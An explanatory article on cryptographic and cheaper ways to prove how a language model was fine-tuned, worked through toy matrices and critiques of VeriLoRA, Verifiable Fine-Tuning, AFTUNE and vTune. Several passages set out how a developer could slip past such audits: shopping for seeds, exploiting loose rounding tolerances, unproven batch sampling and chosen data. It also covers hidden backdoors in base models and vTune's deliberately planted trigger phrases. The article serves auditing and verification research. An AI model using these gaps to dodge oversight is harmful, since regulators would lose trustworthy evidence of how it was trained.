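# Proving fine-tuning stages instead of entire training runs

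## What does a proof of fine-tuning claim?

Developers train large language models in stages. A long first run on general text produces a model that can continue a passage, and shorter fine-tuning runs then turn it into an assistant, a coding tool or a model that refuses dangerous requests. A proof of fine-tuning is a cryptographic proof that a stated training procedure turned one particular model into another during one of these shorter runs. A developer can use it to convince an outsider of this while keeping the training data and the resulting model secret. The proof does not cover the first run.

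Suppose a company releases a chatbot and tells a regulator that it made the chatbot by taking a well-known open model and doing one training run on examples of refusals, with settings that it lists. The company will not show the regulator the examples or the chatbot's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what a model computes) because it treats both as trade secrets. The regulator can question the chatbot, but it cannot tell from the answers alone whether the company started from the model it named, trained it as described, or did a second, undisclosed run.

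### The terms

The *base model* is the model the company starts from, given by its weights. A *checkpoint* is the complete weights at one moment, and a *fine-tuning stage* is a further training procedure that turns one checkpoint into the next. In each step of a stage, the model processes a small batch of examples. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

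Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, then fine-tuning trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most attempts to prove fine-tuning start from LoRA, including *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system since renamed VeriLoRA.

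A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data or weights without revealing them. The company runs its weights and a secret random number through a public function and publishes the result. A good commitment is binding, meaning the company cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn the weights from it. Without the random number, anyone could test a guess about the weights against the published value. The weights of an open base model are already public, so a plain hash of the file is enough.

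With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover (here the company) convinces an auditor (here the regulator) that a statement about committed values is true, and the auditor learns nothing else about them. The auditor relies on *soundness*, which means that a prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. Liao and colleagues bound that probability by adding two kinds of term, the chance that a false computation survives random checks, which is a modest count divided by a number near 2²⁵⁴, and the chance of breaking the commitment. Soundness therefore depends on a mathematical problem staying hard, and in practice also on bug-free software.

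### The procedure statement

Let W₀ be the base weights, D the data and W₁ the final weights. Let the recipe R consist of the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps, and the rule that derives the batch order and every other random choice from a seed s. Let Com(v; r) be the commitment to a value v made with random number r. The company publishes R, s, and the commitments C₀, C_D and C₁ to W₀, D and W₁, and proves the following.

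> The prover knows W₀, D, W₁ and random numbers r₀, r_D, r₁ such that
>
> C₀ = Com(W₀; r₀), C_D = Com(D; r_D), C₁ = Com(W₁; r₁),
>
> and W₁ = Train_R(W₀, D; s).

This is the *procedure statement*. Its first three equations tie the hidden values to the published commitments, and the last is the substantive claim that running the recipe on D from W₀ with seed s produces W₁. The statement follows the general definition of a proof of training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), in which a party proves that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for a single fine-tuning stage that starts from a public model.

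The auditor needs proof that the company knows suitable weights and data, not just that they exist. With the strongest hiding commitments, a given commitment is compatible with every possible value if one picks the right random number, so suitable weights and data would exist for any three commitments. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns proofs of training for decision-tree models, requires in its definition that whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it. Cryptographers call this stronger property knowledge soundness.

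The equals sign in the last line also needs care, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers while training hardware rounds decimals. The recipe therefore has to fix a number format or allow a margin. Akgül and colleagues accept each weight if it falls within a stated tolerance. This is sensible, but it also gives a dishonest prover some room to deviate, and an auditor should know how much deviation can accumulate over thousands of steps.

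### What the auditor sees, and who chooses it

| Item | What the auditor sees | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights W₀ | A commitment, or the weights themselves if the model is open | Whoever trained the base model; the company picks which model to start from |
| Data D | A commitment | The company |
| Recipe R | Everything | The company, unless a regulator prescribes it |
| Seed and batch order | The rule, and in some designs the order itself | The company, unless someone else supplies the seed |
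| Activations, gradients, optimiser states | Nothing | Nobody: they follow from the items above |
| Final weights W₁ | A commitment | Nobody: they follow from the items above |

The data row should worry the regulator most. The company calls its run *safety* fine-tuning, but the equations in the statement would hold just as well if D had nothing to do with safety. To check what D contains, an auditor needs a further proof. Akgül and colleagues include each example's source, licence and preprocessing in the data commitment, and let the prover show that the batches respected quotas, for instance on the mix of languages. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage arrangement. The provider first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the value of any function of the committed data and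 weights, with a proof that the provider computed it correctly. The regulator could then ask, say, what share of the examples a given classifier labels as refusals.

The protocol of Liao and colleagues proves the arithmetic of each step but not how each batch was drawn from the dataset, so a prover could train the model on the same few convenient examples at every step. Akgül and colleagues offer two modes of sampling. In the first, the prover derives the batch order from a public seed, which closes this gap because the auditor can recompute the order. In the second, the order stays secret, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that every example used belongs to the committed dataset. This excludes outside examples but does not by itself stop the prover from reusing the same few members of the dataset.

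If the company picks the seed, even a public one, it can train privately with a hundred seeds and publish the run it likes best. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a registry record the commitments and the recipe before training starts. This stops the company from changing them afterwards, but not from trying out seeds before it registers. The auditor could prevent that by drawing the seed after the company has committed to its data. The number of steps raises a similar problem. Abbaszadeh and colleagues let the prover leave it open and issue a new model commitment and a new proof after every iteration. This suits developers, who often stop when test results look good, but it means the company reports the step count at the end without having committed to it at the start.

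### A model with four weights

In a toy case, the model is a 2-by-2 matrix W, which turns an input x into the output Wx. The loss is half the squared distance between Wx and a target y. The recipe is one gradient step with learning rate 0.1 on a dataset of one example.

```
W₀ = | 2  1 |      x = | 1 |      y = | 2 |
     | 0  3 |          | 2 |          | 7 |
```

The base model's output is W₀x = (4, 6), so the error e = W₀x − y is (2, −1). The gradient of this loss is exᵀ, so each entry is the error in its row multiplied by the input in its column. The step subtracts a tenth of the gradient.

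```
gradient = |  2   4 |      W₁ = | 1.8  0.6 |
           | -1  -2 |           | 0.1  3.2 |
```

The new output is (3, 6.5), half as far from the target as before.

The company commits to the four numbers in W₀, the four in the example, the four in W₁, and the error e, an intermediate value that the auditor never sees. The proof must establish six equations between these committed numbers. Two are for the entries of e, and four are for the entries of W₁ = W₀ − 0.1·e·xᵀ. A real stage has the same form, with many more equations and some less convenient functions.

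The company might want to cheat by making the lower-right weight 5, because that value produces some behaviour it does not want to disclose. If it commits to the altered matrix, the last equation fails, since 3 − 0.1 × (−1) × 2 is 3.2, not 5. The company would then have to break soundness to convince the auditor that a false equation holds. If it secretly swaps the base model instead, C₀ no longer matches the hash of the public one.

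The company also cannot find a different example that honestly leads to the altered matrix. One step on one example always changes the rows by multiples of the same vector x, and the change the company wants, (−0.2, −0.4) in the first row and (0.1, 2) in the second, does not have that form. The company could still commit to the honest W₁ and run the altered matrix on its servers. The stage proof does not rule this out, but a later proof about the deployed model would, because the company would have to open C₁ to different numbers, and binding prevents that.

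A company can also cheat without forging anything if it will accept any matrix with a large lower-right entry. Suppose it trains on the example x = (0, 1) with target y = (1, 53). The error is (0, −50), and the step changes only the last weight, from 3 to 8. The proof passes, as it should, because the stated recipe did turn the committed base weights into the committed final weights. The company cheated only by choosing data that would produce the large entry it wanted. With thousands of steps and a secret dataset, it would have far more freedom.

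### Two weaker claims, and one with a misleading name

An auditor may want only a limit on how the weights changed, whatever the recipe. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) formalises this as W₁ − W₀ ∈ F. The class F might contain all changes below a certain size, all changes of low rank, or all changes that touch only a few entries. In the paper's scheme, the verifier sets F, not the fine-tuner. The claim leaves out the data, loss and steps, so even a direct edit of the weights by hand can satisfy it. In the toy model, the honest step and the jump from 3 to 8 both have rank one, so they would pass a rank-one bound, while the altered matrix with the 5 would fail it. A structural bound never implies a procedure, but a procedure statement implies a structural bound whenever the recipe guarantees one. For example, LoRA with matrices of width eight cannot change a weight matrix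 by more than rank eight.

The other weaker claim is that the stage took a certain number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, the unit in which developers count training compute. The toy step takes twenty: eight to find the error, eight to form the gradient and scale it, and four to subtract it. Once the recipe and model size are public, anyone can do this count for a real stage, so the procedure statement already implies a compute figure for the stated run. That figure covers only the stated run. A company that tried a thousand examples before settling on one would have used 20,000 operations and could truthfully prove a run of twenty. A compute figure also doesn't identify the recipe, since any recipe with the same number of operations would produce it.

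Some work published under the name "proof of training" makes none of these claims. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. Committing first keeps the trainer from tuning the model to the test. Because the proof covers no training steps, the computation it requires does not grow with the length of training. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds of proving time for the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They contrast their statement with the original one by Garg and colleagues, which asserted that a declared algorithm had produced the model, and they warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance. The regulator might well prefer a refusal score on fresh prompts to a proof of the training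 recipe, but a model that started from another base, or learned to refuse in some other way, could receive the same certificate.

### The base model's own history

All three claims, about procedure, structure and compute, take the base model W₀ as given, and none covers how it was made. In *zkDL* (2023), an earlier proof system for neural-network training, the prover puts the data, labels and initial weights into a single commitment. This fixes the initial weights but doesn't show where they came from. Liao and colleagues take the frozen weights as an input to their protocol, and Shang and colleagues assume a trusted provider. In the toy model, too, whoever supplied the values 2, 1, 0 and 3 could have trained them, copied them or typed them in.

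A proof of fine-tuning deliberately leaves out the model's first training run because proving that run would take too long. Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of an image network with 10 million parameters. A language model's first run takes a great many iterations on a network hundreds or thousands of times larger.

How much the regulator loses when a proof covers only fine-tuning depends on what a "well-known" base model is. If the base model is open, the regulator can download it, compute the hash, compare it with C₀ and run any tests it likes on the weights. If the base is the company's own unpublished model, a matching C₀ shows only that this stage started from the weights the company committed to earlier. In either case, the proof does not establish who trained the base model, on what data, or whether it already contains a backdoor, a hidden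 behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

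## How is a fine-tuning step proved?

An auditor could check the six equations of the four-weight model one at a time, but a training step on a real language model takes billions of multiplications on secret numbers. A practical proof therefore has to let the auditor check all the multiplications together, using a few random combinations of the hidden numbers. *VeriLoRA*, presented by Liao, Wang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes such a proof for LoRA fine-tuning and reports the resources it needs on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

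### One LoRA step

A Llama-style model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block multiplies its input by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values. It compares queries with keys to calculate how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others, and mixes the values in those proportions. The feed-forward block then transforms each token separately. VeriLoRA attaches the adapter matrices B and A only to the matrix W that produces the values.

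In the forward pass, the prover runs a training text through every layer and computes the loss from the model's predictions. In the backward pass, the prover goes from the last layer to the first and works out how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. This gives a gradient matrix G for W + BA in each layer, and the chain rule turns G into gradients for the two adapter matrices. With learning rate η, the update is

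> B_new = B − η·G·Aᵀ
>
> A_new = A − η·Bᵀ·G

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which VeriLoRA proves with the sumcheck protocol. A few functions in the attention and feed-forward blocks need a different method, based on public tables. Both methods end with claims about hidden matrices, which VeriLoRA checks using polynomial commitments. All the arithmetic is in a finite field, the whole numbers modulo a prime near 2²⁵⁴, but the examples below use ordinary integers.

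### Checking a matrix product

Suppose we apply the toy base model W to two inputs, which are the columns of X. The prover claims that the outputs are Y = WX.

```
W = | 2  1 |      X = | 1  1 |      Y = | 4  2 |
    | 0  3 |          | 2  0 |          | 6  0 |
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, say u = 3 for rows and v = 5 for columns, and uses them to blend each matrix into a single value. The first and second rows get weights 1 − u = −2 and u = 3, and the first and second columns get weights 1 − v = −4 and v = 5. Setting u to 0 or 1 would pick out a single row, while other values mix the rows. Cryptographers call the function that maps u and v to the blended value the multilinear extension of the matrix. If Y = WX, blending either side must give the same value.

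```
rows of Y:       -2·(4, 2) + 3·(6, 0) = (10, -4)
then columns:    -4·10 + 5·(-4)       = -60

rows of W:       -2·(2, 1) + 3·(0, 3) = (-4, 7)
columns of X:    -4·(1, 2) + 5·(1, 0) = (1, -8)
their product:   (-4)·1 + 7·(-8)      = -60
```

A false Y would pass only for rare choices of u and v. The auditor now has to check one claim, that a sum of two products equals −60, instead of four claims, one for each entry of Y. In a model whose matrices are 4,096 wide, the sum would have 4,096 products, which is too many to check by hand, and all of them would be secret.

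The sumcheck protocol shortens the sum. The two products are the values at w = 0 and w = 1 of the polynomial

> g(w) = (−4 + 11w)(1 − 9w) = −4 + 47w − 99w².

The prover sends g. The auditor confirms that g(0) + g(1) = −4 − 56 = −60, picks a random point such as w = 2, and computes g(2) = −306. The only check left is that the blend of W at (3, 2) times the blend of X at (2, 5) equals −306. The blends should be 18 and −17, and 18 × −17 = −306.

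Suppose the prover had changed the lower-right entry of Y from 0 to 1. The blend of Y would then be −45, and the prover would have to send a different polynomial whose two values add up to −45. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and the auditor has nearly 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so it would almost certainly pick one where the false polynomial differs from the true one.

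Each round of this kind halves the number of products in the sum, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by the inputs for 2,048 tokens takes about 34 billion multiplications. The prover has to do all of them, while the auditor checks 12 short polynomials and a final product.

### Checking softmax and activations

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but some of the model's functions are not short combinations of those. Attention uses softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to one. Llama's feed-forward block uses an activation function called SwiGLU, which contains x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For these functions, the prover and auditor agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every hidden input-output pair appears in it. Cryptographers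 call this a lookup argument.

Here is a crude table for x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The last row merges each pair into one number using a multiplier that the auditor picks at random, here 10.

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, in tenths | −2 | −3 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| Input + 10 × output | −22 | −31 | 0 | 71 | 182 |

Suppose the hidden computation used the function three times, twice on input 1 and once on input −2. The merged hidden values are 71, 71 and −22. The prover commits to them and to a count of how often each table entry occurs. The auditor then picks a random β, and the prover shows that

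> 1/(β + 71) + 1/(β + 71) + 1/(β − 22) = 2/(β + 71) + 1/(β − 22).

The left side has one term for each hidden value, and the right side has one term for each table entry used, multiplied by its count. If the prover had used the false pair (1, 9), the left side would contain 1/(β + 91), and no counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of β. Since both sides are sums, the prover can use sumcheck to show they are equal.

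VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries each, too few to list every possible input. For SwiGLU, the prover splits each input into a coarse part and a remainder, uses the coarse part to select the table entry, and proves with further lookups that the split is correct. For softmax, the prover splits the exponent into digits. For instance, e⁻³·⁷ is e⁻³ × e⁻⁰·⁷, so two tables of ten entries can cover a hundred exponents. VeriLoRA uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each. A single table covering the same exponents would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

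### Connecting the checks to hidden weights

After the sumcheck, the auditor has a claim such as "the blend of W at (3, 2) is 18" but cannot see W to check it. With a polynomial commitment, the prover commits to W once and can later prove the value of its blend at any point. It is called a polynomial commitment because the blend is a polynomial in the auditor's random numbers.

VeriLoRA uses a scheme called Hyrax, which arranges the values in a grid and commits to each row. Anyone can add these commitments together. From the commitments to the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with multipliers −2 and 3, the auditor can compute a commitment to the blended row (−4, 7) without learning the entries of any row. The prover then needs to prove only that −1 times the blended row's first entry plus 2 times its second is 18. A prover who had changed a value in the grid after committing could not do this, because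 the commitment would be to a different row.

The value 18 leaks a little information, since it reveals one combination of the secret weights. Plain sumcheck leaks such values, while the zero-knowledge version hides them behind further commitments. The auditor doesn't need to be present to pick random numbers, because the prover derives each one by hashing all the messages and commitments so far. Changing a commitment therefore also changes the random numbers used to test it.

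### What the tests measured

Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on six models, using a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor and a batch of one training sample. Proving the step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for OPT 13B, and making the commitments took longer than proving.

| Model | Time to commit (s) | Size of commitments (MB) | Time to verify (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
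| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 156 | 136 | 1.87 |
| OPT 6.7B | 285 | 165 | 1.95 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 232 | 183 | 2.23 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 299 | 228 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 304 | 225 | 3.49 |
| OPT 13B | 554 | 233 | 3.73 |

The forward and backward passes account for almost all of the proving time. Proving the adapter update took a fraction of a second on every model. The prover handles the layers one after another, so it never needs more than the card's 80 GB of memory at once, even though it allocates between 2,573 and 3,920 GB in total over the step.

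The slowdown appears to be smaller than the roughly three orders of magnitude that Liao and colleagues state, based on their own figures. An ordinary step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took about 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments included. Most of the committed weights never change, so a prover could in principle reuse their commitments in later steps.

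These measurements cover a much simpler step than developers normally run. Real batches often contain dozens of samples. VeriLoRA proves plain gradient descent on the value matrices, whereas developers commonly put adapters on several matrices in each layer and use an optimiser such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Liao and colleagues give neither the length of their sample nor the rank of their adapters, so the times are hard to scale to another setting.

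### What the printed protocol leaves open

Liao and colleagues describe their guarantee as end-to-end, but their published protocol has gaps. The conference version still does not prove how the prover drew each batch. It also includes no explicit proof for the final output layer or the loss, which is where the desired outputs enter the calculation. If the software has the same gap, a prover could feed any gradient into the last layer, and the remaining proofs would show only that the backward pass propagated it correctly.

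Some of the smaller pieces have problems too. None of the named sub-protocols covers layer normalisation, the rescaling that comes before each block. The softmax proof checks the digits, the exponentials and their product, but the listed checks don't include one that each row of attention weights adds up to one. Without that check, a prover could scale a whole row up or down. The matrix check, as printed, adds up the entries of the product without random row and column weights. In the toy example, it would accept a Y with 5 and 1 in the top row instead of 4 and 2, because the total is the same. The standard protocol uses random weights to prevent this, so the printed formula may be a slip.

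The link between steps is also unclear. Liao and colleagues commit to the base weights and the initial adapters, and they tie the checks within the protocol together so that the prover cannot alter intermediate values later. They do not state that the adapters at the end of one step must be the adapters at the start of the next. Without that condition, a prover could string together valid proofs of unrelated steps. Fixing this adds little work, since the same commitment can serve as the output of one step and the input of the next. The code is public, and an auditor would have to read it to find out whether each of these gaps is in the implementation or only in the write-up.

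### A fuller design with doubtful figures

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, an October 2025 preprint by Akgül and colleagues, aims to close several of these gaps. The design uses a Merkle tree to commit to the dataset. The tree hashes the examples in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. Proving that an example belongs to a set of 200,000 takes only about 18 hashes. Each step proof contains fingerprints of the model before and after the step, so an auditor can see that consecutive steps connect. The design also covers AdamW, including its running averages, and requires the softmax weights to add up to one within a tolerance.

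A long run would leave the auditor with thousands of step proofs. Akgül and colleagues combine them through recursive aggregation, in which the prover makes a new proof that two earlier proofs were valid, then combines the new proofs in pairs until only one remains. Ten thousand step proofs take 14 levels to combine. The team reports that this takes 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors, and that a laptop can check the final proof, which is about 4 MB, in 181 milliseconds.

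Their proving times look far shorter than VeriLoRA's. They claim 16.8 seconds per step for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank-16 adapters, with texts of 2,048 tokens. Hiding which examples are in each batch adds about 6 percent, and doubling the text length raises the rank-8 time to 40 seconds.

An auditor should not rely on these numbers yet. Akgül and colleagues do not name the proof library or the base model, although the model's size should largely determine how much computation the proof takes. They describe the hardware as a server with up to four 80 GB graphics processors but do not give the make. They write that they publish container files and verification scripts but do not say where to find them.

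The paper's numbers also don't fit together well. It counts 10,000 steps in an epoch (one pass through the data), but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make 3,125 steps. It estimates a few million constraints per step, where a constraint is an equation like the six in the toy proof. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so either the model is small or the proof relies on an unexplained shortcut. The design is a useful list of what a complete proof should contain, but the reported 17 to 31 seconds need independent replication.

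### Rounding

Graphics processors normally train models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two runs that correctly follow the same recipe can end with slightly different weights.

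Proof systems use fixed-point arithmetic instead of floating-point. They multiply every number by a constant such as 2¹⁴ and round it to a whole number before calculating. The order of additions then doesn't affect the result, but the proved computation differs from the one the training hardware would normally do. The company can either release the fixed-point model or prove that its ordinarily trained model is close to it.

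Releasing the fixed-point model can reduce quality somewhat. Akgül and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.2 percent at rank 8 and 2.9 percent at rank 16. Liao and colleagues do not compare the quality of their proved models with that of ordinary ones. The optimiser may also need more precision than the fixed-point format provides. With 14 binary digits after the point, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00006 apart, and any smaller quantity may round to zero. Akgül and colleagues set the constant that keeps AdamW from dividing by zero to 0.00000001, which would round to zero unless the optimiser uses a finer format. They do not describe such a format.

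Proving closeness requires a tolerance, and a loose one can undermine the proof. The rule Akgül and colleagues give, as written, accepts each new weight within a margin equal to the error allowed in the softmax, 0.003 by default, plus an allowance for rounding. They do not state their learning rate, but rates of 0.0001 to 0.0002 are common for LoRA, and an AdamW step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. At those rates, the margin would be at least 15 times the size of a typical honest update. Over a hundred steps, a dishonest prover could push any adapter weight by 0.3 in a direction of its choosing and still pass. Akgül and colleagues report that proofs failed when they changed the learning rate or an optimiser constant, but the proof compares those settings directly with the published recipe, so the test doesn't show what a prover could do within the margin.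 A sound design would need a tolerance based on how far softmax errors can actually move the weights, which would probably have to be much smaller.

### Cheaper evidence

An auditor who can accept less than a cryptographic proof can avoid most of this overhead. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents AFTUNE, a scheme in which the developer trains on ordinary hardware in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and keeps records for later spot checks. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The developer saves each block's inputs and outputs and sends hashes of them to the client. Afterwards, the client picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it is running, recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the records without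 revealing the weights to the client.

For Llama-3.1-8B, recording increased the training time for 2,048 samples from 62.8 seconds to between 74 and 86 seconds, depending on the block size. This overhead of 18 to 36 percent compares with a factor of more than a hundred for VeriLoRA. Recording used 131 to 201 GB of storage, and checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. Jin and colleagues' method can cover full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

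In return, the client gives up certainty. If a developer tampers with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the client checks ten, the client has about a 65 percent chance of catching it. If the developer tampers with just one block, the chance is 1 percent. Jin and colleagues argue that the risk of discovery would still deter a commercial provider. That seems reasonable for a company that wants to save on computing costs, but it is less reassuring if the worry is a single deliberate edit to the weights. The client must also trust the maker of the protected processor, and the comparison still needs a tolerance for rounding. When Jin and colleagues tested the check on ordinary model use rather than training, errors in a common 16-bit format were too large for it to be of much use. In an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, the verifier also repeated training steps and compared the results, and researchers,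 including some of its inventors, later found attacks that exploited the tolerance.

vTune requires no record of the training at all. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, designed it for customers who send data to a fine-tuning service and want to know whether the service used it. The customer adds a small number of special examples, about 0.5 percent of the dataset in the main experiments. Each has an unusual trigger phrase at the end of the prompt and an unusual signature phrase at the start of the answer. The customer later sends the finished model about ten prompts with the trigger and looks for the signature. Technically this is a backdoor, though one that the customer planted on purpose.

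A model that had never seen the examples would be extremely unlikely to produce the signature, so even one match in ten is strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues report p-values around 10⁻⁴⁰ on models of up to 13 billion parameters. They estimate the chance of a lucky guess from 1,600 sampled phrases and have no strict upper bound on it, so the exact exponent should be treated with some caution. *vTune* (Zhang, Potti and Goldblum, 2024), a workshop version of the work, puts the typical cost of the test at only one to three dollars.

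A match shows that the model learned from the planted examples, but not which base model the service started from, how many steps it ran, whether it used the rest of the data, or whether it trained on anything else. Jin and colleagues argue that vTune catches only a provider who skips fine-tuning altogether. In the earlier example, the company chooses the training data, so the regulator would also have to persuade it to include planted examples that the company could not recognise. A missing signature does not prove cheating, since a model can train on the examples and still fail to reproduce the phrase.

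## Why does a proof of low-rank fine-tuning still pay for the frozen base model?

A LoRA proof must cover the computation through the frozen base model as well as the small matrices B and A, even though LoRA typically leaves more than 99 percent of a model's weights unchanged. Every change to B and A depends on the model's error, which depends on all the frozen matrices between input and output. The toy base matrix turns the input (1, 2) into (4, 6), and subtracting the target (2, 7) gives the error (2, −1). If the auditor did not check the multiplication by the base matrix, the company could claim whatever output gave the error it wanted, and so push the adapter in any direction it chose.

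The backward pass also uses the frozen weights. If the toy matrix W₀ sits above another layer that has an adapter, updating that adapter requires passing the error e down through W₀, which means computing W₀ᵀe = (4, −1). This product uses the same four frozen numbers, and a wrong value in it would corrupt the update just as a wrong output would.

### Counting the operations

In a model with N parameters, nearly every parameter sits in a weight matrix and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. In the backward pass, ordinary training does two calculations for each matrix W with input x and error e. It computes Wᵀe to pass the error to the layer below. It also computes exᵀ, the gradient for the weights, and adds it to the gradients from the other tokens in the batch. Over the whole model, each calculation takes about 2N FLOP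 per token, bringing the total to about 6N.

This count leaves out the attention scores, which would add less than a tenth for a 7-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens. It also leaves out the optimiser, which runs once per step rather than once per token.

LoRA never changes W, so training can skip computing exᵀ. It still needs Wx and Wᵀe, so the total falls to about 4N. These are the operations per token for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a rank-8 adapter:

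| Calculation | Full fine-tuning (million FLOP) | LoRA (million FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Input through W | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Error back through W | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Gradient for W | 33.6 | 0 |
| Everything to do with B and A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100.7 | 67.5 |

The number of trainable values falls 256-fold, but the work falls by only a third. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and such adapters only on its value matrices has about 3,300 times fewer trainable values than weights, yet a training step still takes about 4N operations per token. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, also puts the compute at about 67 percent of full fine-tuning, a figure it takes from Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 study of the same title.

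This saving depends on the order of calculation. The equations that Liao and colleagues give for VeriLoRA first form the complete gradient G for each adapted matrix, then multiply it by A and B. If X holds the inputs for all tokens and E the errors, then G = EXᵀ, and the gradient for B is GAᵀ = E(AX)ᵀ. Computing AX first therefore gives this gradient without forming G. Forming G adds little computation in VeriLoRA because the value matrices it adapts make up only about 8 percent of a model like LLaMA-2 7B. With adapters on every matrix, forming G would eliminate the whole saving.

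### What LoRA takes out of the proof

The ratio of 4 to 6 does not carry over to proving time. To prove a matrix product with sumcheck, the prover combines the rows and columns of each matrix, visiting each entry about once. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by the inputs for 2,048 tokens takes 34 billion multiplications, but the matrix and its inputs together have only 25 million entries. Arithmetic in the finite field is much slower than ordinary arithmetic, but the prover does far fewer operations. It spends most of its time on commitments and lookups, which take a lot of computation for each entry.

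Measurements by Liang and colleagues support this for the forward pass. On models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the linear projections, feed-forward matrices and output layer took 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, while softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the time. These shares are approximate because the team added up separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers instead of timing one complete proof, but the gap between softmax and the matrices is wide.

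Softmax takes a lot of computation to prove because attention compares every token with every other token, and repeats this in each of several parallel "heads". With 32 heads, one layer has 8.4 million scores for 512 tokens and 134 million for 2,048 tokens, and LoRA doesn't reduce the number of scores.

| Part of a step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, with softmax and activations | All layers | All layers |
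| Errors passed back | All layers | Down to the lowest adapter |
| Weight gradients | N values | B and A only |
| Optimiser update | N values | B and A only |
| New commitments to weights | N values | B and A only |

The optimiser can matter more to a prover than its small share of the FLOP suggests, because AdamW divides one running average by the square root of another, and neither a division nor a square root is a simple sum or product. A prover for full fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model would have to handle 13 billion such roots and divisions in every step. If the model has 40 layers of 40 heads, a batch of 16 texts with 512 tokens each has only about 6.7 billion attention scores. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the batch would have 107 billion scores, and the optimiser would be minor by comparison.

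Shrinking the adapters further saves almost nothing, since their update is already a negligible part of VeriLoRA's proving time.

### Committing to a matrix once

Freezing the weights helps most clearly with commitments. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to a model, while VeriLoRA's times work out to 23 to 52 seconds per billion on a similar graphics processor. At either rate, committing to a 7-billion-parameter model takes minutes. In full fine-tuning, the weights change at every step, so the prover has to commit to the whole model again each time. With LoRA, it commits to the frozen weights once and afterwards only to the new adapters. For LLaMA-2 7B with rank-8 adapters on the value matrices, the adapters contain about 2.1 million numbers, and committing to them would take less than a tenth of a second per step at VeriLoRA's rate.

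A fixed matrix also lets the prover merge checks from different steps. The toy product in the previous section applied W to two inputs, written as the two columns of X. The second column could also come from a later training step. The prover can therefore put the inputs from every step side by side and prove a single, very wide product, as long as it commits to all the inputs and outputs before it learns the auditor's random numbers.

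If the prover handles the steps separately, it can still merge the remaining claims about W at the end. Suppose one step ends with the claim that the blend of W at (3, 2) is 18, and another that the blend at (2, 3) is 19. Each blend is a weighted sum of W's four entries, 2, 1, 0 and 3. Once the prover has fixed both claims, the auditor picks a random multiplier, say 10, and adds ten times the second claim to the first.

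```
blend at (3, 2):     2·2 -  4·1 -  3·0 +  6·3 =  18
blend at (2, 3):     2·2 -  3·1 -  4·0 +  6·3 =  19
18 + 10·19:         22·2 - 34·1 - 43·0 + 66·3 = 208
```

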